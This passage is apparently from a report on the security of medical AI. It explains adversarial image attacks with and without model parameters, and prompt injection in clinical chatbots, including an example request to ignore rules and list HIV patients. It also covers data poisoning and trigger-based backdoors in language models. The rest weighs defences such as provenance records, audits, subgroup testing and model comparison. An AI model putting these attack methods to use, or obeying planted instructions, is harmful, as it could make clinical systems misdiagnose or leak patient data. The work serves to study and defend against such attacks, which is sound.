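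Without the weights, the attacker can only guess the directions, so most of the changes cancel out. The sum then typically moves by about 0.01 and the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. In this example, knowing the weights makes the same amount of alteration 224 times as effective.

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but at any given image it has a slope for each pixel, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Anyone with the parameters can compute it in one pass. The fast gradient sign method then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε:

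x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. The gradient changes as the image changes, so a stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It keeps the total change to any pixel within ε.

### Attacks made on a surrogate

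An attacker without the parameters can use the gradient of a surrogate model to alter inputs and rely on the alterations transferring to the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes how Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate using only the labels that a hidden network returned. More than 84% of the altered inputs misled the hidden network.

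Wetstein, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested how similar the surrogate has to be. They trained two common network designs on each of three collections: 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue. Some networks started from random parameters, while others were pre-trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, before learning the medical task. The alterations were about as large as in the X-ray example above.

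The table gives the target's AUC. At 0.5 the model does no better than chance, and below 0.5 it tends to rank healthy images as more suspicious than diseased ones. The target and surrogate were trained on the same medical images.

| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target with random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
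| Same design, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, both with random start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different designs, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, both with random start | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Pre-training made the retina models much easier to fool. When the target and surrogate had the same design and were both pre-trained, the attack almost completely reversed the target's ranking, even though the attacker never saw the target's parameters. Pre-training also made the X-ray models easier to fool, but less so. It made the lymph node models harder to fool, and did not improve their accuracy. Wetstein and colleagues suspect that the more a network benefits from pre-training, the more it retains from ImageNet and the more it resembles other networks with the same pre-training.

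Shuffling the same pixel changes into random positions lowered the retina model's AUC only from 0.86 to 0.85 for alterations of this size, so the damage came from the direction of the changes rather than from the added noise.

Keeping the training data secret gave some protection. A randomly initialized retina model had an AUC of 0.86 without an attack. Attacks built on a surrogate of the same design lowered this to 0.44 if the surrogate had learned from the same photographs, to 0.56 if it had learned from different ones, and to 0.75 if it had only half as many. If the surrogate also had a different design, the AUC fell only to 0.80.

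Pre-training can cancel this advantage. In another test, the target was trained on only about 3,900 retinal photographs and the surrogate on about 39,000 others. The pre-trained target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same design, and to 0.45 when the designs differed. With random initial weights, the attack did almost nothing, but the target's AUC was only 0.61 before the attack. A developer with few images therefore can't simply give up pre-training to make attacks harder.

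Wetstein and colleagues didn't give the attacker the target's parameters in any of these tests, so their figures show what makes a surrogate useful but not how much better an attack with the parameters would have done.

### Attacks that use repeated queries

An attacker who can query the target often enough doesn't need a surrogate. The simplest approach would be to alter one pixel at a time and see how the answer changes. For the invented X-ray model, that would take more than 50,000 queries for a single scan, and each alteration would change the predicted risk by less than 0.001 percentage points. An interface that rounds its answers to whole percentages would hide the effect.

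Koga and Takemoto's search avoids both problems. It looks for a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that misleads a model when added to almost any image. The search starts with no pattern. In each round it picks a smooth, wave-like pattern at random and adds a little of it to a whole set of images. If the model's total confidence in its original answers falls, the search keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the pattern. To steer the model towards a chosen diagnosis, the search keeps the changes that raise the model's confidence in that diagnosis.

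The tests covered models for skin lesions, retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography, and pneumonia on chest X-rays, using three network designs. The results with known parameters come from an earlier paper by the same group.

| Goal | With the parameters | With answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of answer, skin lesions, one design | About 90% | 79% |
| Any change of answer, chest X-rays, best result | About 80% | About 50% |
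| The most serious diagnosis, all three tasks | Above 90% | 61–98% |
| The normal or most harmless common diagnosis | High | Mostly no better than random noise |

The comparison favours the attacks with parameters because they also used 7 to 10 times as many images, which may account for some of the gap. However, the range of 40% to 80% for attacks without parameters leaves out four of the 18 combinations of task, design and type of pattern that were below 40%, the lowest being 5.5%.

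The last two rows matter most for a hospital because they show that the value of secrecy depends on the attacker's aim. A fraudulent biller who wants a scan to show disease could do nearly as well without the parameters. Someone who wants to hide disease would usually fail, although one of the three X-ray designs classified 97% of altered images as normal. Koga and Takemoto suggest that the search may stall because many images already have the common diagnosis, so few changes raise the model's confidence much further. If so, a better search might bring the success rate closer to that of an attacker who has the parameters.

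The attack also takes many queries. A round tests each change on every image in the set, and the search ran for up to 5,000 rounds. With 200 X-rays, a full search takes between one and two million queries. A clinic that sends 200 studies a day would take 14 to 27 years to send that many. Koga and Takemoto argue that the number matters little because the attacker can reuse the finished pattern on any image, but the attacker must first finish the search. A limit on queries to a cloud service would stop this version of the attack, but not if the attacker has the software on a device and can run it continuously.

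This search also needs confidence scores. If the model returns only labels, an attacker can start from an image altered so heavily that the model mislabels it, then reduce the alteration step by step while keeping the wrong label. Newer methods of this kind, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, need far fewer queries than the first ones, but they work on one image at a time. Koga and Takemoto did not test a universal pattern against models that return only labels.

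### Why public starting weights weaken concealment

In the earlier example, a vendor keeps a public network unchanged and trains only a new last layer. The public part, f, turns an image x into a list of numbers, and the secret last layer, h, turns that list into a diagnosis, so the model's answer is h(f(x)).

The attacker doesn't know h, but can compute f and its gradient exactly. They take a scan x with a tumour and a scan z from a healthy patient, and alter x slightly until f(x′) is nearly the same as f(z). The secret layer h then receives nearly the same numbers for both scans, so it normally gives both the same diagnosis, whatever its parameters are. The attacker can do this without querying the model. Keeping h secret only prevents them from finding the smallest alteration that would change the diagnosis.

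If the vendor retrains the whole network, f changes and the attacker's version is out of date, though it may still be close. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies this situation, where the attacker has full access to the public network but knows nothing about how the target's developer trained it further. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers the same threat and describes attacks in which altered images keep working after fine-tuning and after the developer has added defences. Both study image models in general, not clinical ones.

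Earlier attacks of this kind aimed only to cause an error of any kind. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the target gives the particular answer the attacker wanted. Any error can hurt a patient, but fraud usually requires a particular diagnosis, so success rates that count any error overstate how useful an attack would be to a fraudster.

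### Tests on newer medical models

Developers increasingly build on foundation models, large networks that are trained on huge collections of images and adapted to many tasks. If many hospitals use products built on the same few foundation models, an attacker who uses one of those models to prepare manipulated images has many possible targets.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) tested this with tissue images. The researchers used one foundation model, UNI2-h, to compute a single fixed pattern, then added it to images for seven models, including UNI2-h. For each model, they had trained a simple classifier on unaltered images. The pattern reduced accuracy substantially, including on models that were not used to make it.

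Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked models that describe medical images in words. Their method, MedFocusLeak, finds the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis, leaves it unchanged, and alters up to ten patches of the background. These changes make four public image networks, all versions of CLIP, treat the patches as if they showed a false diagnosis, and they draw the model's attention away from the diseased area. In one case, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal.

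The researchers altered 1,000 images and sent them to six models. A language model rated how misleading each answer was. The final score, out of 1, combines this rating with the altered image's similarity to the original.

| Target | Kind of model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL | General, open | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | General, open | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical, open | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | General, closed | 0.41 |
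| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General, closed | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, open | 0.34 |

The attack didn't use the parameters of any of the six models, so the lower scores of the two closed models aren't evidence that hiding parameters helped. An open model had the lowest score. Ghosh and colleagues point out that MedVLM-R1 and Gemini both reason step by step before answering, which may make them harder to mislead. A score of 0.41 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong.

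In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) compared attacks made with and without the model's parameters on four collections of medical images. Against vision transformers, a newer type of network, attacks succeeded at least 99.5% of the time with the parameters and 84.5% to 100% without them. Against older convolutional networks, they succeeded 79.6% to 99.5% of the time with the parameters and 52.8% to 95.4% without them. The gap nearly disappeared when the attacker combined the gradients of several surrogate models, with success rates of 93.4% with the parameters and 92.3% without them.

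These figures are weak evidence that secrecy no longer matters, because the networks were trained on ImageNet and never on medical images. Such networks can't diagnose anything, and any wrong answer on an altered image counted as a success, so the rates probably include many errors that the networks would have made anyway. Among the vision transformers, success had almost no correlation with the size of the alteration (0.01). That would make sense if the alterations caused few of the errors, although it could also happen if even the smallest alterations were enough to cause them.

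None of the three studies measures attacks both with and without access to the parameters on the same clinically trained model, so it is unclear whether the gap between the two has narrowed since 2021. Transferred attacks still work on recent medical models, and attackers have better surrogates than they used to because developers tend to build on the same few public networks.

### Instructions hidden in records and images

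Models that read text receive the developer's instructions and the patient's data as one stream and can't reliably tell the two apart, a weakness that has little to do with their parameters. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack in which someone supplies an input that the model treats as instructions instead of data. In the direct form, the attacker types the instruction. A user might tell a poorly secured hospital assistant to ignore its rules and list every patient with HIV. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a referral letter with a line of white text on a white background.

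*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection in 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial language models. The researchers inserted hostile instructions through a simulated webhook, a link that passes data automatically from one program to another. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of those with extremely high potential for harm, which included recommending thalidomide and other drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy.

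The patients weren't real, so the study doesn't show how many people would have followed the advice. But the attacks succeeded more often than most of the image attacks above, even though the models' owners kept the parameters secret. The testers who got Doctronic's chatbot to accept a tripled opioid dose didn't need the parameters either.

Instructions can also reach a model through an image, because many models now read any text in a picture. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) studied this danger for cancer images in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, and Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) studied it for surgery in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. Hospital scans commonly have a label in the corner, so a planted sentence may attract less attention than a strange pattern across the lung.

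Such an attacker can still use the parameters to run an automated search for odd strings of characters that push the model towards a chosen answer, but has little reason to do so when plain language works nine times out of ten.

### The case for hiding the parameters

Hiding a model's parameters helps protect it against manipulated images. Without the parameters, an attacker needs a good surrogate model or a very large number of queries, and many attempts fail. Wetstein and colleagues cite earlier work which concluded that medical models are easier to attack than models for everyday photographs, because an attacker with the parameters needed to make only tiny alterations. When they tested attacks without the parameters, the alterations became visible before the attacks reached full strength. A radiologist or a checking program is more likely to notice a larger alteration.

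The errors an attack causes can also reveal it. In Koga and Takemoto's X-ray test, the pattern made the models report pneumonia in almost everyone. A fraudster who alters one scan might go unnoticed, but an intruder who adds the pattern to every scan in a hospital would cause a sudden rise in pneumonia reports that doctors would question.

Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, argue against requiring models with transparent rules because people can game such rules more easily than a black box. This is plausible for a short list of rules, but it doesn't follow that a black box is safe, and the paper doesn't test how much protection one gives.

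Wetstein and colleagues recommend that developers also keep the architecture, starting weights and training data details private, and consider custom designs instead of standard ones. They would use such measures only alongside direct defences, and only if the measures don't make the model much less accurate. They also want developers to publish how they evaluated the system.

### The case against relying on secrecy

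Hiding the parameters makes it harder to find an altered scan that the model would misread, but such scans still exist. An attacker who finds one by another route faces no further obstacle, and can keep preparing images on a surrogate model out of the vendor's sight. All the failed attempts seen in the tests above would then happen on the attacker's own computer, and the vendor's logs may contain only a single ordinary query.

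Some defences make a network's gradient useless even to someone who has the parameters, and researchers have mistaken this for security in the past. For example, a model might round each pixel to one of eight shades before analysing it. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves its shade the same, so the computed gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. The model looks secure in a test that uses only gradient attacks. But slightly larger changes still move pixels to the next shade, and the model is as easy to mislead as before. An attacker can leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient, use a surrogate model without it, or search with queries, which need no gradient.

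*Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to get past defences that obscure a model's gradients. Koga and Takemoto give the example of networks whose internal functions have sudden jumps, which make the gradient hard to estimate. They note that attacks using only a model's answers are probably useful against such defences.

Secret parameters hide the gradient differently, by keeping the attacker from calculating it, but the same error is possible. If a vendor tests its model only with attacks that don't use the parameters, a good result may mean that the testers had a poor surrogate. The vendor has the parameters, so it can run the stronger test that uses them.

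### What adversarial training adds and costs

Adversarial training tries to correct the mistakes themselves. During training, the developer repeatedly alters images to fool the current version of the model, then trains it to give the correct answer for the altered images. Formally, the developer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

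The inner part finds the worst alteration δ for each image, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. Unlike secrecy, any protection this gives can survive a leak of the parameters. But it covers only the kinds and sizes of alteration the developer included, and it does not protect against a sentence planted in a record.

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that adversarial training cut the success of attacks on a skin lesion classifier by 58%, lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 12% and made training take about 1.8 times as long. The evidence is weak because the experiment they describe is a poisoning attack on the training data, and they don't explain how they tested altered inputs. They also claim that a combined defence preserved 89% of the original accuracy and that it lowered accuracy by only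 3%, which can't both be true as worded.

The trade-off is well known, however, and it is harder to accept in medicine than elsewhere. If a model is right for 900 of 1,000 ordinary patients and loses 12 percentage points of accuracy, 120 more patients get a wrong result, even if no one attacks the model. A developer may reasonably accept a small loss for software that decides insurance payments, but no loss for a tool that only suggests which scan a radiologist should read first.

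Adversarially trained models also need to be tested with attacks made on surrogate models. Wetstein and colleagues cite research in which adversarial training protected models less well against attacks made on another model than against attacks made on the defended model. This can happen if training flattens the model's gradient near the training images, which hides the model's mistakes without correcting them.

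Cleaning the input takes fewer resources than retraining the model. When Ghosh and colleagues tested standard cleaning methods, such as adding random noise, the judge's score for misleading answers fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 for Qwen and from 0.68 to about 0.32 for BioMedLlama-Vision. A hospital would have to check that the cleaning doesn't also remove faint signs of disease.

### Who can change an input before the model sees it

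Wetstein and colleagues advise developers to ask whether users have a reason to manipulate the model's answer, and whether they could change its input without anyone noticing. Both depend on how the image or text reaches the model:

- A patient who photographs a mole at home and uploads the picture controls the whole file. Most patients want a correct diagnosis, but someone who is seeking sick pay or a prescription may not.
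- A clinic that sends scans to an insurer's model controls every pixel and may gain money from a particular finding.
- An administrator of the hospital's image archive, or an intruder with the same access, can alter scans of patients who know nothing about it.
- Anyone whose letters, forms or messages enter the record can plant text. This is the largest group, and it needs no special access.

A patient in a hospital scanner has much less control over the input. They can't set individual pixels, and the machine and its software process the image before the model receives it. The experiments on altered images mostly skip this processing. Wetstein and colleagues, for instance, assume the altered image goes straight into the model. Resizing or compression could weaken a faint pattern, so an attacker outside the hospital's network would probably do worse than the attacks in the published experiments.

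People with enough access to add an adversarial pattern to a scan can often do something simpler. For example, a clinic that wants an insurer to pay for a procedure can send another patient's scan under its own patient's name. The model reads a genuine image correctly, so neither secret parameters nor adversarial training would prevent the deception.

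## Checking training data for errors and poisoning

An attacker who can change a model's training data can attack the model without its parameters or access to a patient's scan. Hospitals also introduce accidental errors into the same data, so developers need two kinds of checks. In quality assurance, they look for accidental errors such as wrong labels, duplicate records and missing groups of patients. In poisoning checks, they look for records that someone has designed to look normal and, usually, to pass quality assurance.

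### Finding honest faults

*A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use. The same collection of adult chest X-rays may therefore be excellent for a model used on adults but useless for one used on children.

*The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 dimensions for judging medical training data, derived from 120 publications and grouped into five clusters. The table gives one of the paper's example faults for each cluster, with a check that could find it.

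| Cluster | Example of a fault | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Two radiologists outline the same structure differently | Have a second reader label a sample, and measure how often the two agree |
| Timeliness | Cholesterol values from 20 years ago, used to predict today's risk of heart disease | Compare the dates of the records with the date of use |
| Representativeness | No patients under 30, although the model is for all ages | Count patients by age, sex, hospital and diagnosis |
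| Informativeness | The same record appears more than once | Search for exact copies, then for images that look alike |
| Consistency | A scan report of an abnormal left kidney in a patient who had already donated it | Test each record against the patient's other records |

METRIC sets no thresholds, so the developer has to decide how many missing values or disagreements between readers are too many. Removing every irregularity can also make the data worse. A missing cholesterol value may mean that the doctor saw no reason to measure it, and filling the gap with an average removes that information. Schwabe and colleagues also warn that a model trained on scans with little noise may perform poorly on the noisier scans of daily practice. METRIC lists data poisoning as one aspect of a source's credibility but gives no method for detecting it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in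 orthopaedic research* presents METRIC to a field that lacks comprehensive frameworks of its own.

Leakage between training and test data can occur even when every record is correct. If the same patient's scans are in both sets, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Suppose a model is right about 85% of new patients and 99% of patients it has seen before. If a fifth of the test images show patients from the training set, the measured accuracy will be 87.8%. To prevent this, the developer has to put all of a patient's scans in the same set. Comparing hashes finds exact copies of an image, but saving an image in another format changes its hash, so the developer also has to compare images by appearance.

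### How few poisoned records can be enough

The figure of 100 to 500 manipulated images in Vega Barbas and colleagues' newspaper article comes from a longer analysis by the same team, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026). They argue that this many images are enough for an attack however large the dataset is, and that a poisoned model typically produces the malicious behaviour on 60% or more of inputs containing the attacker's trigger. They ran no attacks. Their eight clinical scenarios are hypothetical, and their estimate that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months is expert judgement.

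Most of the experiments they cite for these figures did not use medical data:

- For ordinary imaging networks, they cite *BadNets*, a 2019 study by Gu and colleagues of backdoors in neural networks generally. They give the test data as standard photograph collections and "some medical imaging datasets", which they don't name.
- For vision transformers, they cite a paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced that type of network.
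- For language models, they cite Wan and colleagues, who poisoned the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, and Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned the human feedback used in training. Neither experiment was medical.

The best evidence that attacking a larger dataset doesn't take more poisoned documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained genuine text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. Those 250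 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They also note that earlier fine-tuning studies, including those by Wan and by Rando and Tramèr, did not examine how the mix of clean and poisoned data affects success. Those two studies therefore can't support the claim that dataset size is irrelevant.

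Abtahi and colleagues attribute the constant number of poisoned samples to repetition. Over three to five passes through the data, 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures in total. But the clean samples repeat just as often, so repetition alone doesn't explain why they fail to dilute the poison. A more likely reason is that the trigger appears in no clean record, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned records.

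If that is right, the finding may not apply to an attack without a trigger, such as one that teaches a model to miss cancer in one group of patients. Every correctly labelled patient in that group contradicts the false labels. If the group has 300 cancers in the data, 250 false labels cover most of them, but if it has 30,000, they cover less than 1%. Abtahi's paper opens with an example in which 250 images among a million make a model miss lung cancers in certain demographic groups. That attack would then work only against groups with few cases in the data.

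*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on specific patient groups using a public collection of 26,684 real chest X-rays. The researchers targeted one group at a time, defined by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of its pneumonia labels in the training data to "no finding". The trained models missed more pneumonia in the targeted group while their overall performance held up. Among the age groups the researchers could assess, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least. For most groups, the bias also appeared on X-rays from two other collections. Because the researchers varied the share of a group's labels they changed rather than the number, their results don't show how many false labels an attacker needs in a dataset of a million.

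In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset for language models, according to a US government notice of the study, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. That percentage can still be a lot of text, since in the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, it would be 2.6 million word pieces, or about 1,500 of their poisoned documents.

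Other researchers have attacked medical language models. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* uses breast cancer as its case study, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers attacks during fine-tuning. A developer can reasonably plan for an attacker who controls a few hundred records, but none of these experiments shows that 250 images can poison a model trained on a million medical scans.

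### Recording where each record came from

Data checks work much better if the developer knows who supplied and changed each record. For an X-ray, this provenance includes the hospital, the scanner, the date, the account that uploaded the image, the person or program that labelled it, and every later change. A developer who starts from a public model should also record where it came from, because a backdoor in a shared model may survive further training. Clinical researchers often build on shared language models such as BioBERT and GatorTron.

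Before each training run, the developer freezes the dataset as a numbered version and hashes every file and label. A million SHA-256 hashes take 32 megabytes. The developer signs the list of hashes so that anyone can check later which data the model learned from. Comparing two versions shows what changed. If 300 pneumonia labels became "no finding" since the last version, and one account made 280 of the changes, a reviewer has a short list of changes to examine.

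It also helps to limit who can make changes. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the insiders who could poison data through their ordinary work. A technician who uploads images doesn't need permission to relabel them, and the system can require a second person to approve each change of diagnosis. A limit on relabelling should be a number of records per account, not a percentage of the dataset, because even a small percentage can allow hundreds of changes. A similar limit on new images would be impractical, since a busy hospital may legitimately upload thousands a month.

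Developing a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, because a hospital's own staff can alter its data. Provenance records also don't show whether a trusted source is dishonest or has made the same mistake for years.

### What a random audit can find

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned images in a dataset of a million, and a reviewer checks n images picked at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one poisoned image is approximately

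P = 1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)ⁿ

For n = 1,000, this gives 22%. To reach 95%, the reviewer must check about 12,000 images, which would contain three poisoned ones on average. Even then, the audit succeeds only if the reviewer recognises at least one poisoned image. The table shows the effect of sometimes missing poisoned images, assuming the reviewer spends one minute on each image.

| Poisoned images the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding one in an audit of 1,000 | Images needed for a 95% chance | Time needed |
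|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 12,000 | 200 hours |
| Half | 12% | 24,000 | 400 hours |
| One in ten | 2.5% | 119,000 | 2,000 hours |

Some attacks aim to make poisoned data nearly impossible for reviewers to recognize. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "clean label" for attacks in which the poisoned data must pass a human check that the label is correct. A reviewer could look at every such record and approve them all. By contrast, anyone who opened one of the gibberish documents in Souly's experiment would notice the gibberish.

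A reviewer who finds a suspicious record still has to decide whether it is a mistake or was planted. If 1% of labels are wrong by accident, an audit of 12,000 images will turn up about 120 mistakes along with the three poisoned images. Provenance helps tell them apart, because accidental errors tend to come from many people, while planted ones may come from a single account.

Knowing where each image came from can also make the audit much smaller. Suppose 50 hospitals each contributed 20,000 images, and all 250 poisoned images came from one hospital. Checking 240 images from every hospital takes 12,000 reviews and again gives a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. If auditors already suspect that hospital, they can get the same chance by checking only 240 of its images.

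A random audit works well for estimating how common labelling errors are, but it is poorly suited to finding an attack that alters only a few records. The developer can also send reviewers the records that matter most, such as those with recently changed labels and those with diagnoses in small groups of patients.

### Screening every record

Software can examine all million images, for example by looking for outliers in how a trained network represents them. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and records the list of numbers it computes for each image just before its final answer. Among images with the same label, the poisoned ones may have different numbers from the rest, because the network responds to the trigger instead of the disease. The k-means method uses these numbers to divide the images into clusters, and a small separate cluster is suspicious. Principal component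 analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the images' numbers differ most and can pick out the images at the extremes.

Kulkarni and colleagues cite a test by Jha and colleagues (2023), in which defences based on k-means and PCA failed against an attack that used trigger images to corrupt labels. A third defence, SPECTRE, had moderate to high success. It uses robust statistics, which a few extreme records can't easily distort. Simple methods could fail on medical images because scans differ by machine, hospital and body size, and those differences may be larger than the trigger's effect.

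Outlier screening can also remove patients with rare conditions. Discarding the most unusual 1% of a million images removes 10,000. Even if these include all 250 poisoned images, the other 9,750 are unpoisoned, and some will show the rare diseases for which the model most needs examples. Having someone review all 10,000 is better, and would take about 170 hours at one minute each.

The method is poorly suited to finding flipped labels, because the images are genuine. The developer can instead train a model on nine-tenths of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeat this with a different tenth each time until every record has a prediction. Reviewers then check the records where a confident prediction differs from the label. This also finds many accidental labelling errors. But if an attacker has flipped most of the pneumonia labels in one group, the model learns the false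 rule and its predictions match the flipped labels.

Influence analysis starts from a mistake and looks for the training records that caused it. The influence of a record z is

I(z) = L(θ₋z) − L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters learned from all the data, θ₋z for those learned without z, and L for the model's error on the case in question. If I(z) is strongly negative, removing z reduces the error, so z is suspect. Calculating these values exactly would require retraining the model a million times, so software estimates them.

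Influence analysis starts from a known mistake, and a hidden backdoor may not have caused one yet. The analysis can also miss records that reinforce each other. If 250 records contain the same error, removing one barely changes the model's answer because the other 249 remain. If the developer knows which hospital supplied each record, they can retrain the model with one hospital's records left out at a time. For 50 hospitals, that takes 50 training runs, which may be practical for a small imaging network but not for a large language model.

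### Testing the trained model

A targeted fault can have almost no effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, of whom 40 are under 20 and have pneumonia. A sound model misses the pneumonia in 4 of the 40, and a poisoned one misses it in 24. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the poisoned model detects pneumonia in 40% of these young patients instead of 90%. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, an earlier version of their analysis, warned that standard validation before a product goes on sale concentrates on such overall figures.

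Subgroup tests, which measure accuracy separately for each group, would expose this fault if each group had enough patients. If the test set has only four young patients with pneumonia, a model that finds 40% of such cases still has an 18% chance of finding at least three of the four. Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of their main results because there were too few of them. Their attack on patients under 20 also had no visible effect in the two outside collections, which contained no children.

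The labels in the test set also have to be correct. A developer who splits a poisoned dataset at random puts false labels into both the training and test sets, and the test then counts the model's planted errors as correct answers. The X-ray experiment used clean test labels, but a developer can't assume that theirs are clean. A test set is safer if it comes from another source and was labeled by people who had no access to the training data.

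A model with a backdoor can pass every subgroup test if none of the test images contains the trigger. Testers can add likely triggers, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan or an odd phrase in a note, and see whether the answer changes. But they may have to guess the trigger almost exactly. In the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned models mostly behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that was only similar to the trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training. They did not test whether backdoors planted at the start of training would survive the later safety training that commercial models receive.

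Disagreement between independently trained models can reveal a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger. When a scan contains the trigger, the poisoned model gives the attacker's answer and a clean one doesn't. Abtahi and colleagues propose a system called MEDLEY, which compares models from different vendors with each other and with their own older versions. The hospital first measures how often the models normally disagree, then looks for particular groups of patients for whom disagreement has increased.

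The breakdown by patient group matters because a large rise in a small group barely changes the total. Suppose a hospital runs 1,400 studies a week and two models normally disagree on 4% of them, or 56. If 2% of the patients belong to a targeted group, that group has 28 studies and about one disagreement. If the group's disagreement rate rises to 20%, the hospital's total rises only to about 60, which looks like an ordinary week, but the group's count rises from about one to five or six.

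Nobody has validated MEDLEY in clinical use, as its designers acknowledge, and it is unknown how much computing it needs or how many false alarms it raises. Models trained on the same poisoned data may agree on the same wrong answer, and even products from different vendors can share a public dataset or a base network. When models disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and a new version may differ from its predecessors because it is better.

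Software can also check a language model's statements against known medical facts. A knowledge graph stores such facts as links between concepts, for example that a drug treats one disease and is dangerous in another. Alber and colleagues used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen their models' answers. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall) and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). It also gives an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 85.7%, but that score and the recall imply a precision of about 80%. Either way, about one flag in five was a false alarm.

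Harmful answers should be rarer in ordinary use than in a test, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags. If half the answers in the test were harmful, these figures would mean that the screen flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a set of 10,000 answers, it would then catch 92 of 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag more than 2,200 others. The actual number of false alarms depends on how the researchers composed their test. A knowledge graph also can't confirm a fact too new to be in it, and it may not help when an answer is harmful because it leaves something out.

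The screen checks the finished model's answers, so it limits the harm from poisoned training data but doesn't remove that data. A developer could run a similar comparison on medical text before training, although the reported figures might not apply. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the study, told NYU Langone that language models rely heavily on unverified training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the study that benchmark scores can't be the main sign of safety, and recommends testing for misinformation and checking answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

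The design of some models makes implausible errors easier to notice. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements. If a poisoned version placed a landmark outside the face, a simple rule would catch it. Such a rule wouldn't catch a missed lung tumour, because a report of a healthy lung is plausible.

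### When the data stay in different hospitals

Federated learning makes most of these checks harder, because nobody outside a hospital can audit its images or labels. A dishonest hospital can train on poisoned data, or skip the training and calculate a harmful change to the model directly.

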